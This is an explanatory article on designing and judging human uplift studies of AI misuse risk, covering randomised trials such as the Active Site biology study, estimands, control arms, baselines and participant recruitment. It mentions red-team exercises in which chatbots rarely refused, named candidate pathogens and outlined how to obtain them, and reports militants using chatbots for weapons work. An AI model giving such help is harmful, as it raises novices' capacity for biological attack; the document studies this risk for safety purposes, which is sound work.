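# Designing and Judging Human Uplift Studies of AI Misuse Risk

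## What a human uplift study measures and where the method came from

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give both the same task. One group gets the AI system and the other gets a stated alternative, usually the open internet. The difference in their results is the uplift. Economists and education researchers run such experiments to learn whether AI helps office workers or pupils. Misuse researchers worry about such help because a system that teaches a beginner to grow cells might also bring someone closer to making a pathogen. Governments and AI companies want to know how much closer before anyone tries.

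Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran one such comparison in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the web and the newest large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the web, and the organisers blocked language models on their laptops and on the network. Both groups had the same laboratory, the same list of materials and no teacher, so any difference in their results too large to be explained by chance was probably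 due to access to the models.

### Why test people, and why two groups of them

An automated test, in which researchers give the model questions or tasks with no human participant, is much quicker. By early 2025, models were scoring very high on such tests in biology. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to an essay by one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. But such a score measures what the model can answer when a competent tester asks the right question in full. A novice has to work out what to ask, understand the reply, notice when it is wrong, and then carry out the work by hand, and some of the model's help can be lost at each step.

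The clearest measurement of the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three groups each had a different language model to consult, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5 percent of cases, which was worse than the control group.

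The transcripts show two points at which the models' help was lost. First, a relevant condition came up in only roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Second, users left correct suggestions out of their final answers. They could not tell the good suggestions from the bad. The models offered about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7 percent.

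Those figures should not be applied to weapons or hacking, because the participants had a short exercise and no reason to practise, the models were of an older generation, and a determined attacker with months to spend would presumably show a smaller gap. The lesson that does apply is that nobody could have predicted the gap from the model's scores. Bean and colleagues compared results on matching medical exam questions with results in the conversations and found them largely uncorrelated. They also tried a cheaper substitute for people, a second language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real ones and did not reproduce the variation among them.

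Interest in uplift studies grew once models outscored experts on automated tests, because those tests could no longer settle how dangerous the models were. A developer could cite a score below the experts' as a reason to think the danger was small, but a high score does not show that the danger is large. The Active Site study found no significant difference in completing the core tasks. According to METR, this result surprised most of the domain experts and experienced forecasters who had made predictions.

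In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker, and judges assess the plan or attempt they produce. Without a second group that has only a search engine, the judges cannot estimate how much the model helped. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes this criticism of a 2023 exercise in which users gathered information from language models about developing and deploying a pathogen. They might have found some of that information with a web search. Red-teaming is still useful for finding out what information users can get from a model and whether they can get around its refusals.

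### Arms, endpoints and the play of chance

Researchers call the groups in a trial "arms". The treatment arm gets the AI system and the control arm gets the alternative. If the alternative is the web without language models, the control is called "internet-only". An endpoint is an outcome on which researchers compare the arms, and the primary endpoint is the one they name in advance as decisive. Naming it in advance matters because a trial with twenty possible outcomes will usually show a striking difference on one of them by luck. Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as their primary endpoint and treated success on single tasks as secondary.

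Random assignment allows researchers to attribute a difference in results between arms to the model. If participants chose their own arm, the more motivated and technically able might choose the model, and their success would look like the model's effect. Random assignment balances ability, motivation and all other traits across the arms, including traits nobody recorded, but only on average. Any single assignment can leave one arm a little stronger, so researchers use statistics to judge how large a difference chance alone could produce.

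In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, 30 succeed with the model and 20 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the risk ratio (the success rate in the treatment arm divided by that in the control arm) is 1.5. If access to the model made no difference to anyone, the same 50 people would have succeeded whichever arm they were in, and random assignment put 30 of them in one arm by chance. If the assignment were repeated many times, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 14% of the time, so the p-value is 0.14. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant.

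The 95 percent confidence interval is more informative. It gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and the method used to calculate it captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 trials. Here it runs from about −2 to +22 points. The invented trial is therefore compatible with a model that slightly hinders people or one that doubles their success rate, so it would be a mistake to report the result as "no uplift". With 400 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 4 and 16 points and the p-value would fall below 0.002.

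### What the method borrowed, and where AI strains it

Most of this design comes from clinical trials, as do the practice of using graders who do not know which arm a result came from and the rule that everyone randomly assigned to an arm stays in the analysis. In the Active Site trial, 25 participants left early or attended too few sessions, and Hong and colleagues still counted them as not having completed the tasks. Dropping them would have undermined the random assignment, since people who give up in one arm may differ from those who give up in the other.

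From education and labour economics came experience with a different sort of treatment, a tool that people must learn to use and whose value shows in the quality or speed of their work. A pill works on a patient who knows nothing about pharmacology. A chatbot does not work that way, and its users know perfectly well that they have one, so their expectations become part of the effect. These trials have also shown that the gain can fail to appear. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift" a misnomer for this reason and cite a 2025 trial with software developers by Becker and colleagues. (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial.)

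All these fields use the same logic. Each participant has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with access to the system and Y(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person is in only one arm. With random assignment, researchers can use each arm's average to estimate how the other arm would have done on average if assigned to the same condition. A common estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, is the average effect in a stated population. The subtraction is meaningful only if "with access" is the same for everyone, "without access" is a definite condition, and one person's assignment does not affect another person's result.

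AI complicates each of these. A model's provider may change the model, its filters or its instructions during a trial without announcing it, whereas a drug company does not reformulate its tablets halfway through. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model chosen for a cybersecurity study began to refuse far more requests, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If a change reaches all participants at once, the trial still yields a fair comparison, though the results no longer describe a single version of the system. The comparison becomes less fair if the change reaches only some participants.

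The control condition also changes over time. Search engines and office software now have AI built in, so internet access in 2026 is not the same baseline as it was in 2023, and an uplift figure from one year may not be comparable with a figure from the next. Participants may also not stick to the condition they are assigned. Patients in a drug trial can rarely buy the experimental drug themselves, but participants in an internet-only arm can use a chatbot on their phones against the rules. Trialists call this contamination, and when the model really helps, it will usually make the uplift look smaller than it is.

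### What practitioners report

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running at least one human uplift study. They first published the results in March 2026. The interviews covered 16 studies. Six concerned biology or biological risk, seven aimed at least partly at worst-case misuse, and all but one were randomised trials with at least two arms. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Nine of the studies were public, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons.

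The interviewees named nine kinds of difficulty, which Paskov and colleagues sort by the type of validity each one threatens. Some fall under two.

| Validity | Question for the reader of a study | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Do the task, the access and the control condition match the things they stand for? | Tasks that cover one route to harm out of many; an unsuitable control condition; a model that changes during the study |
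| Internal | Did access to the AI system cause the difference between the arms? | Contamination and tips that pass between participants; uneven skill with AI; participants' expectations; a model that changes for some participants only |
| External | Would the effect hold for other people, settings and times? | Students standing in for attackers; skill with AI that grows from year to year; participants' expectations; sparse documentation; old results applied to new models |

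One interviewee noted that an uplift trial can show how well people use a model today, but a developer deciding on a release often needs to know how well people will use it after two more years of practice.

The scheme leaves out a fourth traditional category, statistical conclusion validity, or whether the numbers support the inference. Paskov and colleagues omitted it because the practitioners they interviewed complained about other things. This reflects the interviews fairly but leaves the list incomplete as a guide to judging studies. For example, with 110 participants split evenly, the invented trial above would have an interval of roughly −6 to +26 points, which includes zero. The interviews also underrepresent AI companies, which run a good share of the misuse studies but employed only one of the 16 practitioners.

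### The studies so far, and who relies on them

The main misuse studies have all been in biology.

- 2023: Early exercises have people seek biological threat information from language models. The one criticised in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has no internet-only group.
- January 2024: RAND, an American research institute, publishes a red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone.
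- January 2024: OpenAI publishes a trial by Patwardhan and colleagues in which biology experts and students answer questions about creating a biological threat.
- May 2025: Anthropic reports on a trial of attack planning in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Trials of later models follow.
- December 2025: *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot with people new to laboratory work. One arm has OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, the other the internet only.
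- February 2026: Hong and colleagues publish the Active Site trial.
- February 2026: *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with several models against novices with the internet on computer-based tasks lasting up to 13 hours.
- November 2026: Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyse the conversations from the Active Site trial for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND.

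Developers are the most direct users of this evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework that ties safeguards to the results of model evaluations. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that all three companies tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. According to the same article, test results, including the scores of novices working with models, influenced such decisions. Legislators also have an interest. Paskov and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of frontier models, and to New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require public reporting of safety evaluations. None of these laws, as they describe them, requires a trial with human participants.

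The trials are hard to fit into a release schedule. According to METR, a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, but the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during the laboratory work alone. Money was less of an obstacle, as the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading automated biology test. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the automated tests that companies apply to each new model in between. This works when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because it can tighten safeguards after a bad result. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the numerical values that make it up, cannot recall the copies, so trial results that arrive six months later come too late.

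## Defining the effect and choosing the comparison group

An uplift figure depends on who takes part, what counts as success, how the researchers handle dropouts and, above all, what the comparison group has instead of the model. Two careful teams can test the same model and publish figures that differ by a factor of two or more because they made these choices differently. A team therefore has to write down the exact effect it wants to estimate before recruiting anyone.

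### The causal quantity

Statisticians write the average effect of access as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) and Y(0) are again one person's outcomes with and without access, for example 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing. E stands for "expected value", here the average over everyone in the population the researchers want to learn about. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so the effect can also be written as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Researchers can estimate the first term from the trial arm with access and the second from the arm without it.

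Hong and colleagues report that 68.8 percent of the treatment arm and 55.3 percent of the control arm in the Active Site trial succeeded at cell culture, so the estimated average effect on that task was 13.5 percentage points. Leaving chance aside, these rates are equally consistent with the models helping 13.5 percent of people and hindering nobody, or helping 44.7 percent and hindering 31.2 percent. A two-arm trial cannot distinguish these possibilities because researchers see each person's outcome either with the models or without them, but not both.

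### The five parts of an estimand

Drug regulators worried that readers would misunderstand reported treatment effects, so they agreed on an international guideline, ICH E9(R1), under which researchers define the estimand before designing the trial. The FDA's edition, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), builds an estimand from five parts. The table lists each part for an imagined study of whether a model helps beginners grow cells, along with a change to that part that would make it a different study.

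| Part | In the imagined study | A change that gives a different estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and alternative | Eight weeks with one named version of a model plus the web, against the web without language models | Let the control arm use last year's model |
| Population | Adults with a university education and no laboratory experience | Recruit biology graduates |
| Outcome | Success or failure at growing a harmless cell line to a stated standard | Count the steps each person completes |
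| Departures from plan | People who quit count as failures; people who ignore the model stay in the treatment arm | Leave out everyone who quits |
| Summary | Success rate in the treatment arm minus success rate in the control arm | Divide one rate by the other |

Researchers most often neglect departures from the plan. The guideline calls these intercurrent events, which are events that happen after the start and change what a result means. The FDA describes five ways to deal with them, and each has a counterpart in uplift studies.

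- Treatment policy: use the result regardless of the departure. Someone who abandons the model after a day still counts in the treatment arm.
- Composite variable: make the departure part of the outcome, for instance by counting everyone who quits as a failure.
- Hypothetical: estimate what would have happened without the departure, such as the control arm's success rate if nobody in it had secretly used a chatbot.
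- While on treatment: use only what happened before the departure, such as progress up to the day the provider changed the model.
- Principal stratum: estimate the effect only among people who would behave in a certain way, such as those who would persist for eight weeks in whichever arm they landed.

The choice of which participants to count can change whether a result is statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues counted all 153 participants in the cell culture task, treating those who left early as failures, the one-sided p-value was 0.059. When they counted only the 64 people in each arm who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent and the p-value was 0.025. Only the second result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

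Analyzing only the participants who stayed gives up the protection of random assignment, even when the study is meant to represent an attacker who would not quit. The FDA distinguishes the people who stayed in each arm from the people who would have stayed in either arm, and researchers cannot directly observe who belongs to the second group. Recruiting and paying participants so that few of them leave is a better way to represent a persistent attacker.

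### Being offered a model and using it

Random assignment determines who gets access to the model but not how much they use it. The treatment-policy comparison therefore estimates the effect of being offered the model, averaged over people who used it all day and people who hardly opened it.

Researchers can estimate the effect of using the model by dividing the effect of offering it by the difference in use between the arms. Suppose the offer raises the success rate by 9 percentage points, and 75 percent of the treatment arm and nobody in the control arm use the model. The effect among users is then 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 points. If 15 percent of the control arm also found a way to use it, the estimate is 9 ÷ (0.75 − 0.15) = 15 points, and it applies to the people whose use depended on the offer. The calculation is valid only if the offer doesn't affect the success of people whose use it doesn't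 change, and if it discourages nobody from using the model. It also treats use as yes or no, which is crude because some people may consult the model a hundred times as often as others.

Comparing heavy users with light users inside the treatment arm is a poor way to estimate the effect of using a model. Diligent people may send more prompts and also pipette more carefully, while people who are stuck may send the most prompts of all. Hong and colleagues found no clear relation between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture, but even a clear relation would have been hard to interpret for these reasons. Their participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the effect of having access to the models was probably close to the effect of using them in that trial.

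Because a release is an offer to the public, the effect of the offer is the natural choice for a release decision, but only if attackers would take up the offer about as often as the participants did. An attacker who has chosen a model as his main source of help will use it, so in his case the effect of use is closer to what the developer needs to know.

### Averages, exceptional people and later users

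An average can also mislead when only exceptional results are dangerous. For example, judges might score attack plans from 0 to 100, where a plan needs at least 80 to work and people without AI all score between 30 and 50. One model adds 5 points to everyone's score, while another adds 50 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest. Average uplift is 5 points in both cases, but only the second model gets anyone to 80, and it does so for a tenth of people. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions in this field often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, which an average does not describe.

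A team can make the dangerous threshold itself the endpoint, so that the estimand is the change in the share of people who reach it. This estimate will be imprecise, because few people get that far. Only nine participants in the Active Site trial finished all three core tasks, four with the models and five without. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A team can also define talented people in advance, say as the top tenth on an aptitude test taken before assignment, and estimate the average effect among them. Random assignment protects that comparison, but not one between the top performers in each arm, since nobody knows whether the same people would have been top performers in both.

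Uplift may also depend on how long people have had to learn to use AI. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete newcomer to AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. The effect today and the effect after six months of practice are different estimands because the treatment is different. Giving participants practice before the trial moves the estimate towards the later effect, though no study can provide years of practice. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because people will still be learning to use them long after the trial. The control arm's success rate may also change over time, so uplift will not necessarily keep growing.

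### Three ways to express one result

Let p₁ be the success rate in the treatment arm and p₀ the rate in the control arm. The risk difference is p₁ − p₀. The risk ratio is p₁ ÷ p₀. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p ÷ (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the treatment arm's odds divided by the control arm's.

| Comparison | Success rates | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
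|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: new model against the internet | 12% and 3% | +9 points | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Active Site trial, cell culture | 68.8% and 55.3% | +13.5 points | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Active Site trial, all three core tasks | 5.2% and 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The invented model looks far more powerful than the real ones when compared by ratios, but less powerful when compared by differences. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the two diverge when success is common. In the cell culture task, the odds ratio was 1.8, but there were 25 percent more successes, not the 80 percent a reader might infer. One could also report the same result as a 30 percent fall in failures.

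Risk ratios are unstable when counts are small. The risk ratio on the core tasks was 0.79, which would suggest that the models hindered participants somewhat. If one more person in the treatment arm had finished, it would have been 0.99, and with two more it would have been 1.18.

The risk difference is the easiest measure to interpret when judging danger. If 1,000 people like the participants made the attempt, a difference of 9 points would mean 90 more successes. But attackers differ from the participants, and the real task is usually harder than the test. If the true success rate without AI were 0.03 percent, a model that quadrupled it would add fewer than one success per 1,000 attempts, while a model that added 9 points would still add 90. To apply a result to a harder task, a reader has to assume that either the ratio or the difference stays the same, and a single trial cannot show which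 assumption is right. The ratio is also undefined when nobody in the control arm succeeds. Researchers should publish the number of successes and participants in each arm so that readers can calculate all three measures.

### What goes missing without a control arm

All three measures need p₀, which the best-known early exercise on AI and biological weapons did not measure. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of three or four people without a scientific background spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, for help with causing a pandemic. The participants could also use search engines on their own devices. Each group reported its findings at the end. The chatbots had named candidate pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain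 them. The abstract draws the broad conclusion that such models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once someone credibly identifies those agents.

The exercise cannot show how much uplift the chatbots provided. Even if we assume that all three groups succeeded, so that E[Y(1)] is about 1, uplift is 1 − E[Y(0)], and E[Y(0)] could be anything from 0 to 1 because nobody ran the class with search engines alone. The groups had search engines as well as chatbots, so we can't be sure which of the two produced a particular finding. The outcome was also only a written set of facts, which doesn't show how many participants could have acted on them.

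The work by Soice and colleagues did show, more narrowly, that chatbots publicly available in 2023 would give this sort of information to people with no relevant training and rarely refused. That was a fair reason to run a proper trial. Soice and colleagues call their work a qualitative exercise and say it was not a rigorous set of experiments. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study with 100 participants, included the missing comparison, with "the internet" as its stated baseline.

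### The possible control conditions

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described controls ranging from basic web search to help from human experts. One noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so any result for an assistant depends on which earlier tools the control group keeps. There are four main candidates for the control condition in misuse research.

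| Control arm has | The study estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | What the model adds to a person's own knowledge | Hardly any attacker lacks a search engine, so the figure is too high for most purposes |
| Internet without AI | What the model adds to the tools people had before chatbots | Fewer people live in that world each year |
| An earlier or open-weight model | What the new model adds to the AI that people can already get | The reference point rises with every release |
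| A human expert | Whether the model can stand in for a skilled helper | Experts differ, cost a lot, and are out of reach for many attackers |

If an expert advises participants in the control arm, the trial compares the model's advice with a human expert's. This helps judge whether a group could do without the specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. If the expert instead does the task herself, her result shows only how far novices with a model fall short of an expert, and does not estimate Y(0), the outcome for novices without the model.

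Uplift studies of weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model, explicitly or implicitly, with what people can find by web search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This comparison made sense because early sceptics argued that chatbots could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine could not, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and an internet-only arm tests that claim. The choice of comparison also affects whether a model crosses a company's safety threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, words its shared threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) as significant help to non-experts "as compared to other baseline resources". The same model might pass or fail depending on whether last year's chatbot is one of those resources.

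### One model, two uplifts

Suppose a developer runs a trial with three arms, and 12 percent of participants succeed with the new model, 8 percent with last year's model, and 3 percent with the internet alone. The new model's success rate is 9 percentage points higher than the internet's, or four times as high, and 4 points higher than last year's model's, or 1.5 times as high.

Both are correct. Last year's model added 5 points over the internet alone, and the new one adds 4 more, for a total of 9. The ratios multiply, so 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7, times 1.5 gives about 4. A government can use the 9-point figure to see how much AI of this kind has changed what beginners can do. The developer can use the 4-point figure to see what it would prevent by holding the new model back, provided that people can still get last year's model.

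That proviso matters because, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* points out, a provider can withdraw a closed model, one that runs only on its own servers. If last year's model is closed and the developer retires it when the new one comes out, attackers lose access to it and its 8 percent success rate, and the fair comparison may again be with the internet. An open-weight model with the same success rate would remain available to everyone permanently.

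Comparisons with a larger expected gap are also cheaper because they need fewer participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between 12 and 3 percent, a team needs about 130 people per arm. For the gap between 12 and 8 percent, it needs about 880. A developer that compares its new model only with its last one, in a trial of ordinary size, will therefore often find "no significant uplift" even when the new model does add something. The developer also cannot save money by reusing the 8 percent figure from last year's trial. All the arms have to run at the same time because the participants, their familiarity with AI and perhaps the laboratory have changed since then.

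### A fixed baseline or a current one

Policy writers call the added danger relative to some reference point "marginal risk", and they disagree about whether that point should change over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023 without modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

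The case for a current baseline is strongest when the alternative is freely available. If an open-weight model gives an attacker the same help, a developer doesn't protect anyone by withholding its own model. By January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was a high-level consensus that assessors should judge the risks of openness against existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) adds that a developer that keeps to a fixed historical standard may put itself at a competitive disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

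However, comparing each model only with its predecessor can allow small increases in risk to add up. In the example, suppose the developer's rule allows any model that raises the success rate by no more than 5 percentage points over its predecessor. Last year's model passed, and so does this year's. If the next three models add 4 points each, they also pass, and beginners then succeed 24 percent of the time, eight times the internet rate. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and others call it the boiling-frog problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may let total risk rise undetected.

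The problem gets worse when the baseline is a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company that relies on this comparison has to judge how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, usually from outside. If it overrates the rival's capabilities or underrates the rival's safeguards, it may relax its own safeguards without good reason. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, so increases in risk cannot accumulate from one comparison to the next.

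A testing scheme that looks strict can loosen as the models it uses for comparison improve. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that surpass the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. Under such a rule, a model that called for intensive testing this year could be released next year after a simplified evaluation because the closed models had improved, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

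The fixed baseline is the better primary comparison for a safety threshold, because a threshold that rises as AI models improve gives little protection. Studies should also include a current baseline as evidence of what a particular release would change. Developers who can run only one control arm should use the internet without AI. They should also report the success rate with the new model on its own, 12 percent in the example, because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

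### When the internet contains AI

An internet-only arm is meant to reproduce web use without language models, which is becoming less common. Transformer counts the AI-written summaries at the top of web searches, along with chatbots, among the language models that ordinary people now use. A control participant who uses a standard search engine may therefore receive a language model's answer without breaking any rule.

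If the summaries lift the control arm in the example from 3 to 5 percent, measured uplift falls from 9 points to 7 and the risk ratio from 4 to 2.4, although the new model is just as helpful as before. A team that leaves the summaries on estimates what the model adds to today's web, while a team that blocks them, along with other AI tools in the control arm, estimates what it adds to something like the web of 2022. The match to 2022 is only approximate because blocking these tools doesn't remove articles that other people wrote with chatbots' help or what participants have already learned from chatbots.

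Blocking can also remove help that a real beginner would have. In the Active Site trial, both arms could read discussion forums but not post on them, and Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging to keep out human help. A real beginner could post a question online and wait for a reply. In the trial, only the treatment arm could ask for help, so part of any uplift in such a trial may come from having someone or something to answer questions, which the ordinary internet also offers. "Internet-only" is therefore too vague for a methods section, which should give the dates of the trial, the search engines, whether AI summaries appeared, and whether participants could ask other people for help.

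## Recruiting participants who stand in for threat actors

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so misuse trials usually use students, professionals and domain experts in their place. Paskov and colleagues warn that these participants' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of a real adversary. Random assignment does not remove this difference, because it only makes the trial's two arms similar to each other.

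Threat actors also differ from one another. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists terrorist groups, lone attackers and states among those who might misuse AI for biological weapons. It also reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several companies' chatbots, partly for weapons engineering. According to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek report on an analysis in that newspaper, requests about pathogens that reached Anthropic's models from abroad apparently came from state laboratories. Such records help a team describe the people it wants to represent, but they cannot show how much a model helped, because nobody observed the same people working without it.

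### From a scenario to a recruitment notice

A team starts by listing its imagined attacker's knowledge, hands-on skills, equipment, money, persistence and helpers. It has to recruit participants who already have the knowledge and skills, but it can supply equipment, materials and time. Because it cannot give participants the wish to do harm, it pays them to approximate the persistence that comes with that wish. The criteria for a biological scenario might look like this.

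| Scenario | Include | Exclude | Screening | Recruitment channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Adults with little or no laboratory experience | Anyone with long student or professional laboratory work | Course and job records; a questionnaire on techniques used | Universities, community events, social media |
| Trained individual | Biology graduates with routine laboratory skills | People who have already done the task under study | A practical test of basic skills; a written test on the task | Graduate programmes, alumni lists, contract laboratories |
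| Small skilled group | People whose combined skills match the scenario | Groups with a specialist whom the scenario leaves out | A separate test for each member | Research groups, professional societies |
| Well-resourced organisation | Specialists for each part of the work | People from merely neighbouring fields | Work history; a sample problem from the specialty | National laboratories, government partners |

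The exact wording of a recruitment criterion affects whom a study's results apply to. For the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in mammalian cell culture, molecular cloning or qPCR, a method of measuring DNA. On a 30-point survey of biology experience, 84 percent of the participants scored 10 or less. But half of the participants came from biological fields, and only 18 percent came from outside science and engineering. Many therefore knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience, so the trial is weaker evidence about someone who has never studied science.

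Researchers need to ask participants about their experience with AI separately from their knowledge of biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* classed people as biology novices based on their own accounts of their background, but some of them had already worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts. Such participants could represent a plausible kind of attacker who knows chatbots well but knows little biology, rather than a complete beginner.

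Screening for novices is also easier to cheat than screening for specialists. Anyone who wants the paid work can hide experience or fail a quiz on purpose, but few people can fake skill on a practical test. Course records and CVs are therefore better than tests for enforcing an upper limit on experience, while tests are better for enforcing a lower limit.

### Cost, variance and room for improvement

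| | Novices | People with some training | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Ordinary hourly pay | Higher pay | Professional rates, which may limit the sample |
| Availability | Plentiful near a university | Fewer, and busy with work or courses | Scarce |
| Variance | Similar experience, different aptitude | Wide unless the team recruits a narrow band | Wide, in both specialty and years of work |
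| Room for improvement | Large, but invisible if the task is too hard | Often the easiest to observe | Small on familiar tasks, larger on speed or new problems |

If all 153 people in the Active Site trial had attended every four-hour session, they would have worked 23,868 hours. Their pay would come to about $0.6 million at an assumed $25 an hour, or $2.4 million at $100 an hour, which is more than the whole trial cost. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had to use law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Expert teams are also harder to find than novices, according to METR, and success in novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

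Specialists also differ more from one another. A researcher three years past her doctorate and one who has run a laboratory for twenty years both qualify, and in a small trial such differences can hide the model's effect. A crossover design can reduce this problem by having each participant do one task with the model and a comparable task without it, in random order. If a person's scores on the two tasks have correlation ρ, a crossover with n(1 − ρ) people in total is as precise as a trial with n people in each of two separate arms. With ρ = 0.7, 15 specialists in a crossover give the same precision as 100 split evenly between two arms. However, someone who uses the model first may learn things from it that help her on the task without it, which usually makes the uplift look too small.

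How much participants can improve depends on the task as well as the person. Novices have the most to learn, but a study won't show a difference if nearly everyone in both arms fails. Specialists have proved poor at predicting how novices will perform. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, among others, to forecast the Active Site results. The virologists' median forecast was that 30 percent of the control arm and 40 percent of the treatment arm would complete the three core tasks, but only 6.6 and 5.2 percent did. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave medians of 8 and 16 percent. The groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but every group's median was too high. A pilot with the intended participants is a safer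 guide to a task's difficulty than an expert's opinion.

### Novices or trained people?

Researchers disagree about whom to study. Some favour novices because there are so many of them. Others argue that trained people will reach a dangerous capability sooner, because they ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so a safety threshold based on novices would be triggered too late. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as worrying both that AI will give intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people and that experts could cause more destruction than before.

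A simple calculation illustrates the argument from numbers. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer, or about 250,000 over 25 years. If one in a million of them attempted a mass-casualty attack, and so did one in a million of the 250 million adults without that training, there would be 250 novice attackers and, on average, 0.25 trained ones. A model that raised the novices' chance of success from zero to 0.01 percent would add an average of 0.025 successful attacks. It would have to raise the trained attackers' chance by 10 percentage points to add as many.

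Many novices can therefore pose a greater danger than a few skilled actors, provided that each novice's chance of success rises above zero. A trial of ordinary size could not reliably detect such a small chance. With a success rate of 0.01 percent, fewer than one in a hundred treatment arms of 77 people would contain even one success. So a trial in which no novice succeeds cannot rule out the danger from large numbers of novices, which is the reason to study them.

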